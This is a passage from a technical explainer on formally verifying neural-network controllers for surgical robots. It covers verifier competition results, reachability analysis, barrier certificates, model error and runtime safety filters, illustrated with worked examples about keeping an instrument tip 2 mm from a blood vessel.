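The overall share also depends on which problems are included. Almost a third of the main track's problems came from one benchmark of very small text classifiers, and the winner solved them all. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 benchmarks in the previous year's main track, so the two years' totals aren't comparable.

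### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier can have bugs even if its method is sound. Ladner and colleagues penalised eight of the 13 verifiers for incorrect answers or missing counterexamples. Even the winner had one penalty, on a benchmark designed with counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss.

The scoring can also give a false proof full points if no verifier finds a valid counterexample. When verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce the counterexample. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the next best. Nobody found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most problems with known violations, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so the 200 proofs need independent confirmation.

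Another entry, SobolBox, reports some rules as proved after sampling and optimisation fail to find a violation. Its developer describes these results as unsound, but SobolBox still got full marks on two benchmarks.

Rounding is another problem, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic, whereas a robot's computer rounds every operation. In the two-neuron example, the lowest output is exactly 0, so a rounding error could make it negative. An error of a millionth of a millimetre per second wouldn't matter, but the proof would no longer be strictly true of the running program. A team can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter rule than it needs. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program could check.

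### How much larger robot policies are

Current robot policies are far larger than the networks that verifiers handle well. *SurgVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests vision-language-action models on simulated laparoscopic tasks, includes SmolVLA, with about 0.5 billion parameters, and OpenVLA, which is built on a 7-billion-parameter model. That 7-billion-parameter model is about 50 times the size of the largest network in the table and over 1,800 times the size of the CIFAR-100 networks. *ArthroCut* (2026) builds a policy for cutting bone in knee replacements on a 32-billion-parameter model. Outside surgery, *ScaleVLA* (2026) tests models of up to 552 billion parameters.

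*Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a cut-down policy with 108.7 million active parameters, fewer than VGGNet-16 has. But the policy is built from transformers, and it is over 1,400 times the size of the transformers on which the winning verifier left 77 of 200 problems unsolved.

Those transformers were also simplified, with two or three layers and a substitute for layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a layer's values. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, explain that layer normalisation divides by a number that depends on the input, and that verifiers can bound such a division only loosely. Diffusion policies are also hard to verify, because the bounds get looser with each round of noise removal.

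More computing power would help with memory and running time, but it would not tighten a loose bound on a robot's command. A bound that allows any velocity from 50 mm per second towards the vessel to 50 mm per second away from it is sound, but too wide to show which way the robot will move.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network trained this way classified 83.5% of small test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay correct if every pixel changed by up to two of its 255 brightness steps. For changes of up to eight steps, the corresponding network classified 57.2% of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer would stay correct for only 35.5%.

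### Stating the rule over camera images

The 2 mm rule is easy to state if the controller receives the distance as a number, but "towards the vessel" is slightly harder to express. If v is the commanded velocity and n is the direction from the tip to the nearest point on the vessel, the rule is n · v ≤ 0, which multiplies an input (n) by an output (v). The competition's original file format couldn't express such a product, but the 2026 version supports nonlinear rules.

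If the controller receives a camera image, the team has to specify which images show a vessel closer than 2 mm. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers, and no known formula identifies which combinations show a vessel that close. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that no established method can mathematically model the range of real images a system might encounter.

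Researchers often settle for proving robustness. They take one image with a known correct output and prove that the output stays correct when each pixel changes by a small amount. This covers slight sensor noise but not a vessel that has moved, because shifting an edge by even one pixel may change the brightness of the pixels along it by dozens of steps. Allowing changes that large at every pixel would also include vast numbers of images that no endoscope could produce, and a counterexample among those wouldn't show that the controller is dangerous.

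The MetaRoom benchmark comes closer to a physical rule because its box is set by how much each pixel can change as the camera moves. The camera shifts by around 0.01 mm or rotates by 0.00025 degrees, so the 99% in the table applies to shifts about 200 times smaller than a 2 mm margin.

### Verifying a small controller behind a perception module

One response is to divide the controller in two. A large perception network turns the image into a few quantities, such as the distance and direction of the vessel, and a small network turns these into a command. The small network can be about the size of the ACAS Xu networks, and the team can state the 2 mm rule directly over its inputs. (A later section covers verified controllers for tissue retraction and colonoscopy.)

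The proof then depends on the perception network. With the 1.7 mm sensing error from the first section, the small network must obey the rule for every estimate up to 3.7 mm. The team can prove that it does, but can't prove the 1.7 mm limit, which would require a description of every image the endoscope might produce. The team has to measure the error on test images instead, so the proof no longer covers the worst case and holds only as often as the error stays within that limit.

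Many modern policies don't estimate a distance. They pass along internal numbers with no physical meaning. To handle this, Huang and colleagues froze the visual part of a policy and passed its output through a narrow layer. Using 180 held-out states, they measured how much the numbers in this layer changed when the camera shifted slightly, and took the 95th percentile as the size of the input set. They then propagated that set through the small network that follows the layer, and trained this network to keep the resulting set of commands narrow.

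In simulated manipulation tasks, this training reduced the effect of camera shifts on the robot's commands while preserving its ability to do the tasks. The final guarantee, computed by conformal prediction, is a probabilistic limit on how far a camera shift drawn from a stated distribution will change the command. It doesn't establish that the original command was safe. If the policy would have moved towards the vessel with a perfectly placed camera, it may also do so with a shifted one and still satisfy the guarantee.

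### Using an image generator to define the inputs

Another response is to replace the camera with a network that generates the images. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied this to an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus a few numbers that account for other variation, and produces an image. Joining it to the controller makes one network with only a few inputs, so the team can state the rule in terms of positions. The verifier checks every image the generator can produce for those positions. One benchmark in the 2026 competition joins a taxiing controller to a generator in this way. The combined network has four inputs and 203,000 parameters, and nine verifiers solved all 60 problems.

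The proof covers generated images, so it applies to the real camera only as far as those images match what the camera would record. The extra numbers in the early generators also had no physical meaning, so a proof over all their values didn't correspond to any known range of lighting or weather. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) avoids random inputs by generating a single image for each state. This makes verification easier but leaves out the variation between images of the same scene.

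Akinwande and colleagues instead gave their generator inputs that stand for physical quantities, such as lighting, and built it from operations that verifiers can bound. The generator reproduced unseen images more accurately than earlier ones with up to 130 times as many parameters. They also improved the verification procedure and tested it on a simulated car that brakes for an obstacle. With an earlier generator of greyscale images, the new procedure decided all the starting conditions, whereas the best previous verifier had left 38% undecided. With their own generator of colour images, it decided over 80%. The decided conditions include some from which the car failed.

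Surgery would need a much richer generator. A few numbers can describe the lighting on a road, but not the shape of a fold of tissue or the spread of blood across it. The surgical video model in the previous section could generate such scenes, but a proof based on it would also cover the false grasps it sometimes produces. The verifier would have to carry its bounds through both the video model and the controller, which is far harder than verifying the networks in the competition.

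## Can a proof cover the moving robot as well?

A controller can obey a safety rule for every input and still steer the instrument into the no-go zone, because the rule limits each command separately and the harm may come from several commands in a row.

Suppose a controller is meant to hold the tip at a target 3 mm from the vessel. Let x be the tip's displacement from the target in millimetres, positive towards the vessel, so the tip keeps its 2 mm margin as long as x is at most 1. At each step the controller commands a move of −2.2x. Every move points towards the target, so the controller never commands motion towards the vessel from closer than 2 mm, and it passes the check in the previous section. But every move overshoots the target, because the new displacement is x − 2.2x = −1.2x. A tip that starts at 0.5 goes to −0.6, 0.72, −0.86 and then 1.04, which is inside the no-go zone.

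A proof about the robot's behaviour therefore has to cover the closed loop, which requires equations for how the arm and its surroundings respond to each command. With those equations, a team can calculate forward to find which states the robot could reach from its starting states, or backward to find which states could lead into the no-go zone. It can also look for a function of the state that rules out a breach without calculating individual trajectories.

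### Calculating forward from the start

A forward reachability tool alternates between two calculations. It first bounds the commands the network can give from a set of possible states, using the methods of the previous section. It then bounds where those commands can take the arm before the next command arrives, which gives the next set of possible states. If none of these sets overlaps the no-go zone, no run from the starting states can enter the zone within the period covered.

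A gentler controller might command −0.5x. If the tissue and motors add a disturbance w of up to 0.1 mm per step in either direction, the new displacement is x − 0.5x + w = 0.5x + w. If the tip starts within 1 mm of the target, it is within 0.6 mm after one step and 0.4 mm after two.

A tool that uses plain intervals gets a very different answer. For x between −1 and 1, the command lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the two intervals and the disturbance gives a displacement of up to 1.6 mm. That would require a tip at x = 1 to receive the command +0.5, but at x = 1 the controller always commands −0.5. The tool repeats the mistake at every step, each time starting from a set that is already too large:

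| Step | Furthest the tip can get from the target (mm) | Limit from plain intervals (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 3.85 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 5.88 |
| 5 | 0.225 | 8.91 |

By the third step, the computed set includes the vessel itself, although the real tip is closing in on its target.

The remedy is to keep track of how the command depends on x, as linear relaxation does inside the network. Some slack remains, because the tool can enclose a real network only approximately. If the slack is 0.05 mm per step, the total never exceeds 0.1 mm with this controller, because it halves old errors at every step. In a loop that doesn't shrink old errors, the total reaches 25 mm after 500 steps.

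Tools can also tighten the bounds by splitting the starting set into small boxes, as verifiers do with a network's inputs, and following each box separately.

### What the tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of tools for verifying systems that move or change over time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the July 2026 results for neural-network controllers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The table shows how long three of the tools took to prove that the controller met its requirement on some of the benchmarks.

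| Task | State variables | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 6 | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 20 | No proof | 67 s | 825 s |
| Steering round an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Steering round an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set height | 12 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
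| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | No proof | No proof | No proof |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | 500 | No proof | No proof | No proof |

The number of state variables poorly predicts how hard a system is to verify. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in about half a minute, but no tool verified the four-variable spacecraft, whose speed limit depends on its distance from the other craft. For the pole on a cart, Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high frequency of control steps makes the bounds too loose. CORA did verify this controller when the starting range of each of the four variables was cut to 40% of its original width, but that covers only 2.6% of the original set of starting states. A surgical controller that sends ten commands a second would reach 500 steps in 50 seconds.

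The tools also perform very differently on the same problem. CROWN-Reach divided the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove the result only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower.

Training can make a controller much easier to verify. The two steering controllers have the same architecture, but the developers trained the second on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA needed almost seven minutes to check the first controller and 2.3 seconds to check the second.

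All these networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons, and the longest motion that any tool verified from a full starting set lasted 20 seconds. The 2025 competition used the same 12 benchmarks, and the returning tools proved essentially the same ones. The main change was speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### Calculating backward from the no-go zone

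Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds every state from which the robot might be unable to avoid the no-go zone. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) describes the calculation as a game between two players, where one chooses the robot's commands to keep it out of the zone and the other chooses the disturbance to push it in.

Let s be the full state and l(s) = d(s) − 2 the current margin in millimetres. The value function V(s, t) is the smallest margin reached between time t and the end of the period, T, when both players play optimally. If V is positive, some sequence of commands keeps the tip out of the no-go zone whatever the disturbance. If V is zero or negative, the disturbance can force the tip to the edge of the zone or into it.

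Suppose the tip is 4 mm from the vessel and approaching at 10 mm/s. The arm can decelerate at 50 mm/s² and then back away, while the vessel can move towards the tip at up to 5 mm/s. In the worst case, the gap initially closes at 15 mm/s and shrinks by 15²/(2 × 50) = 2.25 mm over 0.3 seconds before it stops closing. The tip then comes within 1.75 mm of the vessel, which is 0.25 mm inside the no-go zone, so V = −0.25. Although the tip is outside the zone now, no controller can guarantee to keep it out. If the vessel couldn't move, the gap would shrink by only 1 mm and V would be +1.

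To calculate V in general, a program starts at time T, when V is simply the current margin, and works backwards. In discrete steps, the rule is

V(s, now) = min{ l(s), max over commands u of min over disturbances w of V(next state, next step) }.

In words, the value is either the current margin or the best value the controller can guarantee at the next step, whichever is smaller. As the steps become infinitely short, this becomes the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs variational inequality,

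min{ ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(s, u, w), l(s) − V } = 0, with V(s, T) = l(s),

where f gives the rate at which the state changes and ∇V is the slope of V in each state variable. The disturbance can react instantly to each command, which, as *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) explains, makes the result conservative.

V describes the best possible controller. To check a particular learned controller, the team fixes u to the network's command and varies only the disturbance. The team can also let the learned controller run and override it only when V approaches zero, an idea used in some of the safety filters in the next section.

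The standard program stores V on a grid. With 101 points per variable, three variables need about a million values and six need about a trillion. An arm with six joints has 12 state variables (an angle and a speed for each joint), so it would need about 10^24 values, not counting the vessel. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), a tutorial on the method, says that applying it directly is intractable in most cases for this reason. Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit at about five variables.

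DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network, which is trained at random states and times until its output approximately satisfies the equation there. Bansal and Tomlin trained it for 16 hours on a two-vehicle collision problem with three state variables, and it misclassified 0.43% of the state space by volume. Training took 20 hours for a three-vehicle problem with nine variables and 25 hours for a narrow road passage with ten, so computing time grew far more slowly than it would with a grid. But Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors make it hard to provide any theoretical guarantee.

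If the learned V is too low, the robot is unnecessarily cautious, but a V that is too high is more dangerous because the robot may treat an unsafe state as safe. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) therefore trained the network to satisfy a shifted equation with a safety margin ε. They proved that the exact solution of this equation is never above the true V, and is below it by at most ε times the time remaining. On problems with up to 13 state variables, their method classified fewer unsafe states as safe than DeepReach did, and led to fewer collisions in simulation.

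However, a trained network only approximates that exact solution. Givens and colleagues show that a team could correct for the approximation if it knew the network's largest error anywhere. Checking a finite number of points gives only a probabilistic estimate of that error.

*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) gives a statistical guarantee directly. The method draws states at random from a learned safe set for a wheeled robot with three state variables, simulates a run from each and counts the failures. It then uses the same calculation as the Clopper–Pearson bound to put an upper limit on the fraction of the set that is unsafe. But a robot doesn't visit states uniformly at random. If 1% of the set is unsafe and the robot's task keeps taking it into that 1%, it may fail far more than 1% of the time.

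### Certificates

A certificate is a function of the state that proves a property of every run without computing the trajectories. A Lyapunov function L, for example, proves that the state converges to a target. L must be zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every motion. If L falls by at least a fixed proportion at each step, it approaches zero, so the state approaches the target.

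For the gentle controller with no disturbance, L = x² works because the displacement halves at each step, which cuts L to a quarter. After k steps, L is 0.25^k times its starting value. With the 0.1 mm disturbance, L is certain to fall only while the tip is more than 0.2 mm from the target. The certificate therefore proves that the tip approaches a band of 0.2 mm on either side of the target, the same limit the exact forward calculation would eventually reach.

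A barrier function b proves that the state never leaves a safe region. It has to satisfy three conditions:

- b is at least 0 at every starting state.
- b is negative everywhere in the no-go zone.
- If b is at least 0 now, it is at least 0 after the next step, for every allowed disturbance.

The first and third conditions keep b from being negative at any step, so by the second condition the tip never enters the no-go zone. In continuous time, the third condition is usually db/dt ≥ −γb for some positive constant γ. This lets b decrease, but the maximum rate of decrease shrinks as b nears zero. So b at time t is at least b(0)e^(−γt), which is never negative if b(0) isn't.

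For the gentle controller, b = 1 − |x| satisfies all three conditions. If the tip is within 1 mm of the target, the next step leaves it within 0.6 mm, where b is at least 0.4. This single-step check covers runs of any length, whereas forward reachability covers only the steps calculated.

### Learning a certificate from counterexamples

Such a function is hard to find for a realistic robot. One method is to train a neural network as a candidate and have a verifier search for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If the verifier finds one, the team adds it and nearby states to the training data, retrains the candidate and repeats the search. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no such state exists.

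For the tip that needs time to brake, the barrier has to be the current margin minus the distance the gap loses during braking. The verifier would reject the margin alone, b = d − 2, because in a state such as d = 2 mm with a speed of 10 mm per second towards the vessel, b immediately becomes negative. With the vessel moving at up to 5 mm per second and a tip speed of v, subtracting the braking distance gives b = d − 2 − (v + 5)²/100 while the gap can still close. This is the value function from the earlier example, and it is a valid barrier for any controller that brakes fully whenever b reaches zero.

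*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to learned value functions. Its verifier, an SMT solver, searches the whole domain, including the points between training samples, for places where the network violates the equation by more than a chosen tolerance. Once it proves there are none, the true value lies within ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) of the learned one, where ε₁ is the tolerance at the final time and ε₂ is the tolerance in the equation. If ε₁ is 0.01 mm, ε₂ is 0.1 mm per second and one second remains, a team would have to add 0.11 mm to its margin.

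Unlike the statistical bound, this one covers the worst case, but Solanki and colleagues' worked example has only two state variables, position and velocity. The search is also undecidable for general nonlinear equations, so no algorithm can settle every case exactly. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray point out that such a proof certifies the set of states but not the controller derived from the learned value function.

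The loop may also never finish, and the team may not know why. If the disturbance in the gentle controller's example is 0.6 mm instead of 0.1 mm, a tip that starts exactly on target can reach 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.05 mm. No barrier function exists in that case, so retraining the candidate can't help. The team has to change the controller or reduce the disturbance.

### When the model differs from the machine

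The main objection to these proofs is that they concern equations that describe a robot, and the real robot may behave differently. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists perfect models of the robot and its environment among the assumptions that don't hold in practice.

A small difference in timing can reverse a result. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a pendulum controller met its requirement when it updated its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, treats every controller as updating continuously, and it found a run with the same network and pendulum that violated the requirement.

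Proofs usually include this difference as a bounded disturbance. For the gentle controller, the barrier b = 1 − |x| remains valid as long as the disturbance is at most 0.5 mm per step, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1. The proof therefore holds without an exact model of cable stretch, motor lag or tissue motion, provided their combined effect stays within that limit.

Sensing errors use up the same allowance. If the controller misjudges the displacement by e, it commands −0.5(x + e), which adds as much as 0.5e to the disturbance. The 1.7 mm needle-location error from the first section would add 0.85 mm, so the proof would fail even if the tissue stayed still.

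A more accurate model leaves less for the disturbance to cover, so a team can fit the model to recordings of the robot and bound the remaining error. Suppose it measures the error at points 1 mm apart along a line and never finds more than 0.05 mm. If the error can't change by more than 0.1 mm per millimetre, it is at most 0.1 mm anywhere on the line. The limit on how fast the error changes is an assumption, though, and it may fail where the instrument first touches tissue. (Conformal prediction, covered in a later section, bounds the error statistically instead.)

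Givens and colleagues calculate how much model error their safety margin can cover. If the learned value function satisfies the shifted equation everywhere, it remains safe for any model error that changes the equation by no more than ε. For example, if the modelled closing speed of the gap may be wrong by 0.5 mm per second, ε has to be 0.5 mm per second. With one second remaining, this lowers the value by up to 0.5 mm, a quarter of the 2 mm margin.

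Conformance testing checks whether the model's disturbance allowance is large enough for the real robot. The team sends the same commands to the robot and the model, then checks whether every recorded motion lies within the set of motions the model predicts. If one doesn't, the team enlarges the allowance and repeats the proof.

Passing these tests doesn't prove that the machine will always conform. Suppose the largest disturbance in 300 test moves is 0.18 mm. If future moves come from the same source, each has a 1 in 301 chance of exceeding that. A robot that makes ten moves a second would exceed it about twice a minute on average, so a proof that assumes disturbances of at most 0.18 mm would soon no longer apply. The team should prove safety for a larger disturbance if it can, and should compare whole runs as well as single moves.

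### Contact and soft tissue

The 12 competition benchmarks describe vehicles, aircraft, spacecraft and pendulums moving freely. None of them involves touching anything, whereas a surgical robot has to grasp, pull and cut.

The equations of motion change when the gripper touches tissue. Each contact point on the gripper may be clear of the tissue, stuck to it or sliding along it, so four points have 81 combinations, each with its own equations. If a computed set contains some states in which the gripper touches the tissue and others in which it doesn't, the computation has to follow both cases, and the number of cases can multiply at every step. Solanki and colleagues also assume that nearby states change at similar rates. That assumption fails when a rigid tool strikes something hard and its speed changes almost instantly.

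Soft tissue adds far more state variables. A model of a tissue flap with 1,000 points has 6,000 variables, three coordinates and three speeds for each point, which is 500 times as many as the quadrotor has. A team can replace these with a few quantities, such as the distance and speed of the nearest vessel, but the bound on the disturbance then has to cover everything the simpler model leaves out. If the tissue slips from the gripper and springs back, the vessel may move several millimetres between commands. The proof covers such a slip only if the bound includes that movement, and with a bound that large there may be no controller that can keep the 2 mm margin.

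Tissue stiffness and friction vary between patients, and a team can't measure them fully before the operation. Cutting is even harder to model, because it separates points that the equations treat as joined. A proof that the instrument approaches the tissue safely is therefore much more realistic than a proof that covers the cut.

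## Can a safety filter contain an unproven controller?

Runtime assurance leaves the complex controller unproven. A smaller component, the safety filter, checks each command during operation and changes any that could take the robot out of the safe set. The team then has to prove only that the filter keeps the robot in that set, whatever commands the controller sends.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the unproven controller was a person. A student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at almost 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system's engineers didn't need a model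 of how pilots behave to verify it.

### A monitor, a switch and a backup

The F-16 system uses the Simplex architecture. A primary controller does the task, and a simpler backup controller can bring the machine to safety. A monitor checks for danger, and a switch selects which controller's command reaches the motors.

The monitor has to check whether the robot is in a recoverable state, from which the backup can always keep the tip out of the no-go zone. The set of recoverable states is smaller than the safe set, which includes states where the tip is already moving too fast to stop in time, as in the braking example in the previous section.

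Before each command, the monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to. The switch passes the command on if that state is recoverable and sends the backup's command if it isn't. A robot that starts in a recoverable state then stays in recoverable states, because every accepted command leads to one and the backup never leaves them. This argument doesn't depend on the primary controller, which could have 7 billion parameters, so the team can retrain that controller without repeating the proof. If they relied on a count of test runs instead, they would have to start the count again. Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance doesn't replace having some confidence in the primary controller. A poor one would trigger the backup constantly and might never finish the task.

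Aviation has a standard for this design, F3269, from the standards organisation ASTM. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The current one, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also apply to aspects of crewed aircraft and ground systems. It presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for complex functions that developers can't certify by traditional methods. It specifies an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. These parts have to meet the level of assurance set by a safety assessment, but developers may upgrade the complex function after certification. A human may serve as either the complex function or the recovery function. The standard doesn't cover the integration of hardware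 and software, which developers have to address separately.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A switch can make the robot jerk as control passes back and forth between two controllers near the edge of the recoverable set. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. The filter limits the command using the same barrier condition that the previous section used to prove that a given controller stays safe.

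Let d be the distance from the tip to the vessel and b = d − 2 the remaining margin in millimetres. Let v be the commanded velocity away from the vessel, so a negative v means approach. If the vessel is still and the arm follows its commands exactly, b changes at the rate v. The barrier condition, db/dt ≥ −γb, then becomes

v ≥ −γ(d − 2).

The constant γ, called the gain, determines how quickly the tip may use up its margin. With a gain of 2 per second and the tip 5 mm from the vessel, the margin is 3 mm, so v must be at least −2 × 3 = −6 mm/s. If the controller commands −10 mm/s, which would bring the tip into the no-go zone in 0.3 seconds, the filter changes the command to −6 mm/s. The limit tightens to −2 mm/s at 3 mm from the vessel and to zero at 2 mm. If the tip always moves at the limit, its margin after t seconds is 3e^(−2t) mm. The margin is about 0.4 mm after one second and never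 reaches zero.

In three dimensions, v is a vector, and n is the direction from the tip to the nearest point on the vessel. At each step the filter solves

minimise ‖v − v_p‖² subject to n · v ≤ γ(d − 2),

where v_p is the controller's proposed velocity. This is a quadratic program, because the quantity to minimise is quadratic in v and the constraint is linear. (A verifier has to treat n as a variable, but the filter uses its current value.) With a single constraint, the solution is to remove the excess speed towards the vessel and leave the rest alone. If the controller proposes 10 mm/s towards the vessel and 4 mm/s along it, the filter outputs 6 mm/s towards it and 4 mm/s along it.

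The filter also has to allow for errors. If the tip's actual velocity can differ from the command by 1 mm/s, the condition must hold even when the tip approaches 1 mm/s faster than commanded. If the measured distance can also be 1 mm too large, the tip may be only 4 mm from the vessel, with a margin of 2 mm.

| Errors the filter allows for | Condition at a measured 5 mm | Limit on v |
|---|---|---|
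| None | v ≥ −2 × 3 | −6 mm/s |
| 1 mm/s in velocity | v − 1 ≥ −2 × 3 | −5 mm/s |
| 1 mm/s in velocity and 1 mm in position | v − 1 ≥ −2 × 2 | −3 mm/s |

Vessel motion tightens the limit further. If the vessel could move towards the tip at 5 mm/s, as in an example from the previous section, the −3 would become +2, and the instrument would have to retreat.

### Checking commands by looking ahead

A filter can simulate what the backup would do after each proposed command instead of using a formula for the limit. Suppose the tip is 5 mm from a stationary vessel, the controller keeps commanding −10 mm/s, and the arm receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. The first command would take the tip to 4 mm, and braking at 50 mm/s² would take another 1 mm. The filter accepts this command because the tip could still stop at 3 mm. It also accepts the second, after which the tip could stop at exactly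 2 mm. It rejects the third, and the backup brakes the tip from 3 mm to 2 mm. The barrier filter would have slowed the tip from the start.

The simulation can be short as long as it ends in a state where the robot can safely remain, such as at rest outside the no-go zone. Being at rest isn't enough if the vessel might move towards the tip. Hobbs and colleagues add that longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and model error. The backup can be an unproven network, because the filter accepts a new backup plan only after checking it and otherwise keeps the last plan that passed.

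A predictive safety filter searches for a safe plan instead of simulating a fixed backup. It chooses a sequence of commands that starts as close as possible to the command the controller proposed, respects the constraints throughout and ends in a state where the robot can safely remain. If a later search fails, the robot follows the rest of the last sequence found. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies the method to racing cars, where driving at the car's physical limits means trading performance against caution.

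A reachability-based filter overrides the controller only when the Hamilton–Jacobi value V from the previous section approaches zero. If V is exact, this filter has the largest possible recoverable set. *Safety with Agency* (2025) combines reachability with control barrier functions in a filter that changes a racing driver's actions as little as possible.

| Filter | What it does near the limit | What the team must verify in advance |
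|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Makes the smallest sufficient change | From every state in its set, the robot can carry out a command that satisfies the condition |
| Backup switching | Hands control to the backup | The backup's final state is one where the robot can safely remain |
| Predictive | Applies the start of the closest safe plan | The same, and the search finishes in time or an earlier plan is still valid |
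| Reachability-based | Applies the best avoidance command | The computed V is nowhere too high |

All four also need verified limits on model and sensing errors, and a loop fast enough to act on them.

### Running out of safe commands

A correct barrier condition can still require motion the arm can't produce. With a gain of 20 per second, the filter in the example would allow −10 mm/s until the tip was 0.5 mm from the edge of the no-go zone. An arm that decelerates at 50 mm/s² needs 1 mm to stop from that speed, so the tip would end up 0.5 mm inside the zone. With a gain of 2 per second, slowing from −6 mm/s along the filter's limit requires a deceleration of only 12 mm/s².

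A similar problem arises if the controller commands acceleration instead of velocity. How fast the margin changes depends on the tip's current speed, which an acceleration command can't change instantly, so the filter can't enforce the condition on b = d − 2. The team has to include speed in the barrier, as the braking-distance barrier in the previous section did, or use a higher-order version of the condition.

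The speed of the control loop also limits the gain. If the arm holds each command for a time Δt, a tip moving at the speed limit covers a fraction γΔt of its remaining margin before the next command. The tip would therefore enter the no-go zone if the arm held a command for more than 0.5 seconds with a gain of 2, or more than 0.05 seconds with a gain of 20. Old measurements also add position error. In the last row of the first table, the tip may approach at up to 4 mm/s once the velocity error is included. An image that is 0.2 seconds old could then show the tip 0.8 mm farther from the vessel than it really is, which is most of the 1 mm allowed for position error.

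Even with ideal motors, two constraints can conflict. Suppose the tip is in the middle of a 6 mm gap between two vessels. It is 3 mm from each, which meets the 2 mm requirement. But with the error allowances in the table, the condition requires the tip to retreat from each vessel at 1 mm/s, and no command can do both.

Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways of handling conflicts between hazards in aircraft. A combined system can choose a manoeuvre that avoids both another aircraft and the ground, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Separate systems for each hazard are easier to verify, but the switch between them has to deal with the most critical hazard first, which may mean violating another limit.

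Developers of barrier filters often add slack, a term that lets the optimiser break a constraint in exchange for a penalty. The optimiser then always returns a command, but the command may be unsafe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, says instead that a filter needs a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

### A supervisor for motions learned from demonstration

*Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control* (Kumar, Anand and colleagues, 2026), also published in October, describes a supervisor that needs no barrier function. The supervisor oversees a controller that has learned from demonstrations which way to move from each position.

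Before the task, the method divides the tip's possible positions and velocities into a grid. For every cell and every acceleration on a fixed list, it calculates all the cells the tip could reach, given bounded disturbances. It then finds the winning set, the cells from which the tip can stay safe and reach the goal. During the task, the supervisor accepts a command if every cell it could lead to is in the winning set. Otherwise it looks up the accelerations known to be safe and picks the one that best follows the learned motion.

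Kumar and colleagues tested this in 300 simulated trials of handwriting-like movements, 283 of which included obstacles, pushes or both. With their method, the robot reached its goal without a violation in 95.7% of trials and never hit an obstacle. With a filter based on control barrier functions, it reached its goal without a violation in 65.7% of trials and hit obstacles in 18%. However, the researchers had added slack to the barrier filter's constraints so that it always returned a command. The collisions therefore don't show that a barrier filter fails when its conditions hold.

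The supervisor's 13 failures came mainly from running out of time or exceeding joint limits, and 12 of them involved motions learned by a neural network. The grid describes the tip but not the joints, so the guarantee doesn't cover joint limits. Adding the joints would make the grid far larger.

The guarantee also requires the grid to account for every possible movement of the tip, and the arm's acceleration to match the command to within the assumed disturbance. The obstacle map has to match the real surroundings, and the safety distance has to cover the shape of the tool. For moving obstacles, a server recalculates the winning set during the task, so the guarantee also depends on the server always finding one and keeping up with changes in the surroundings. If the server finds none, the robot may carry out the unverified command, whereas a Simplex system would switch to its backup.

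They also ran the supervisor on a real arm while someone pushed it. The arm recovered and avoided a moving obstacle, but the obstacle was virtual, so the test didn't involve detecting one. The final position errors were 8.8 to 9.6 mm, which is within the chosen tolerance of 10 mm but would be far too large for work 2 mm from a vessel.

### How much a verified monitor covers

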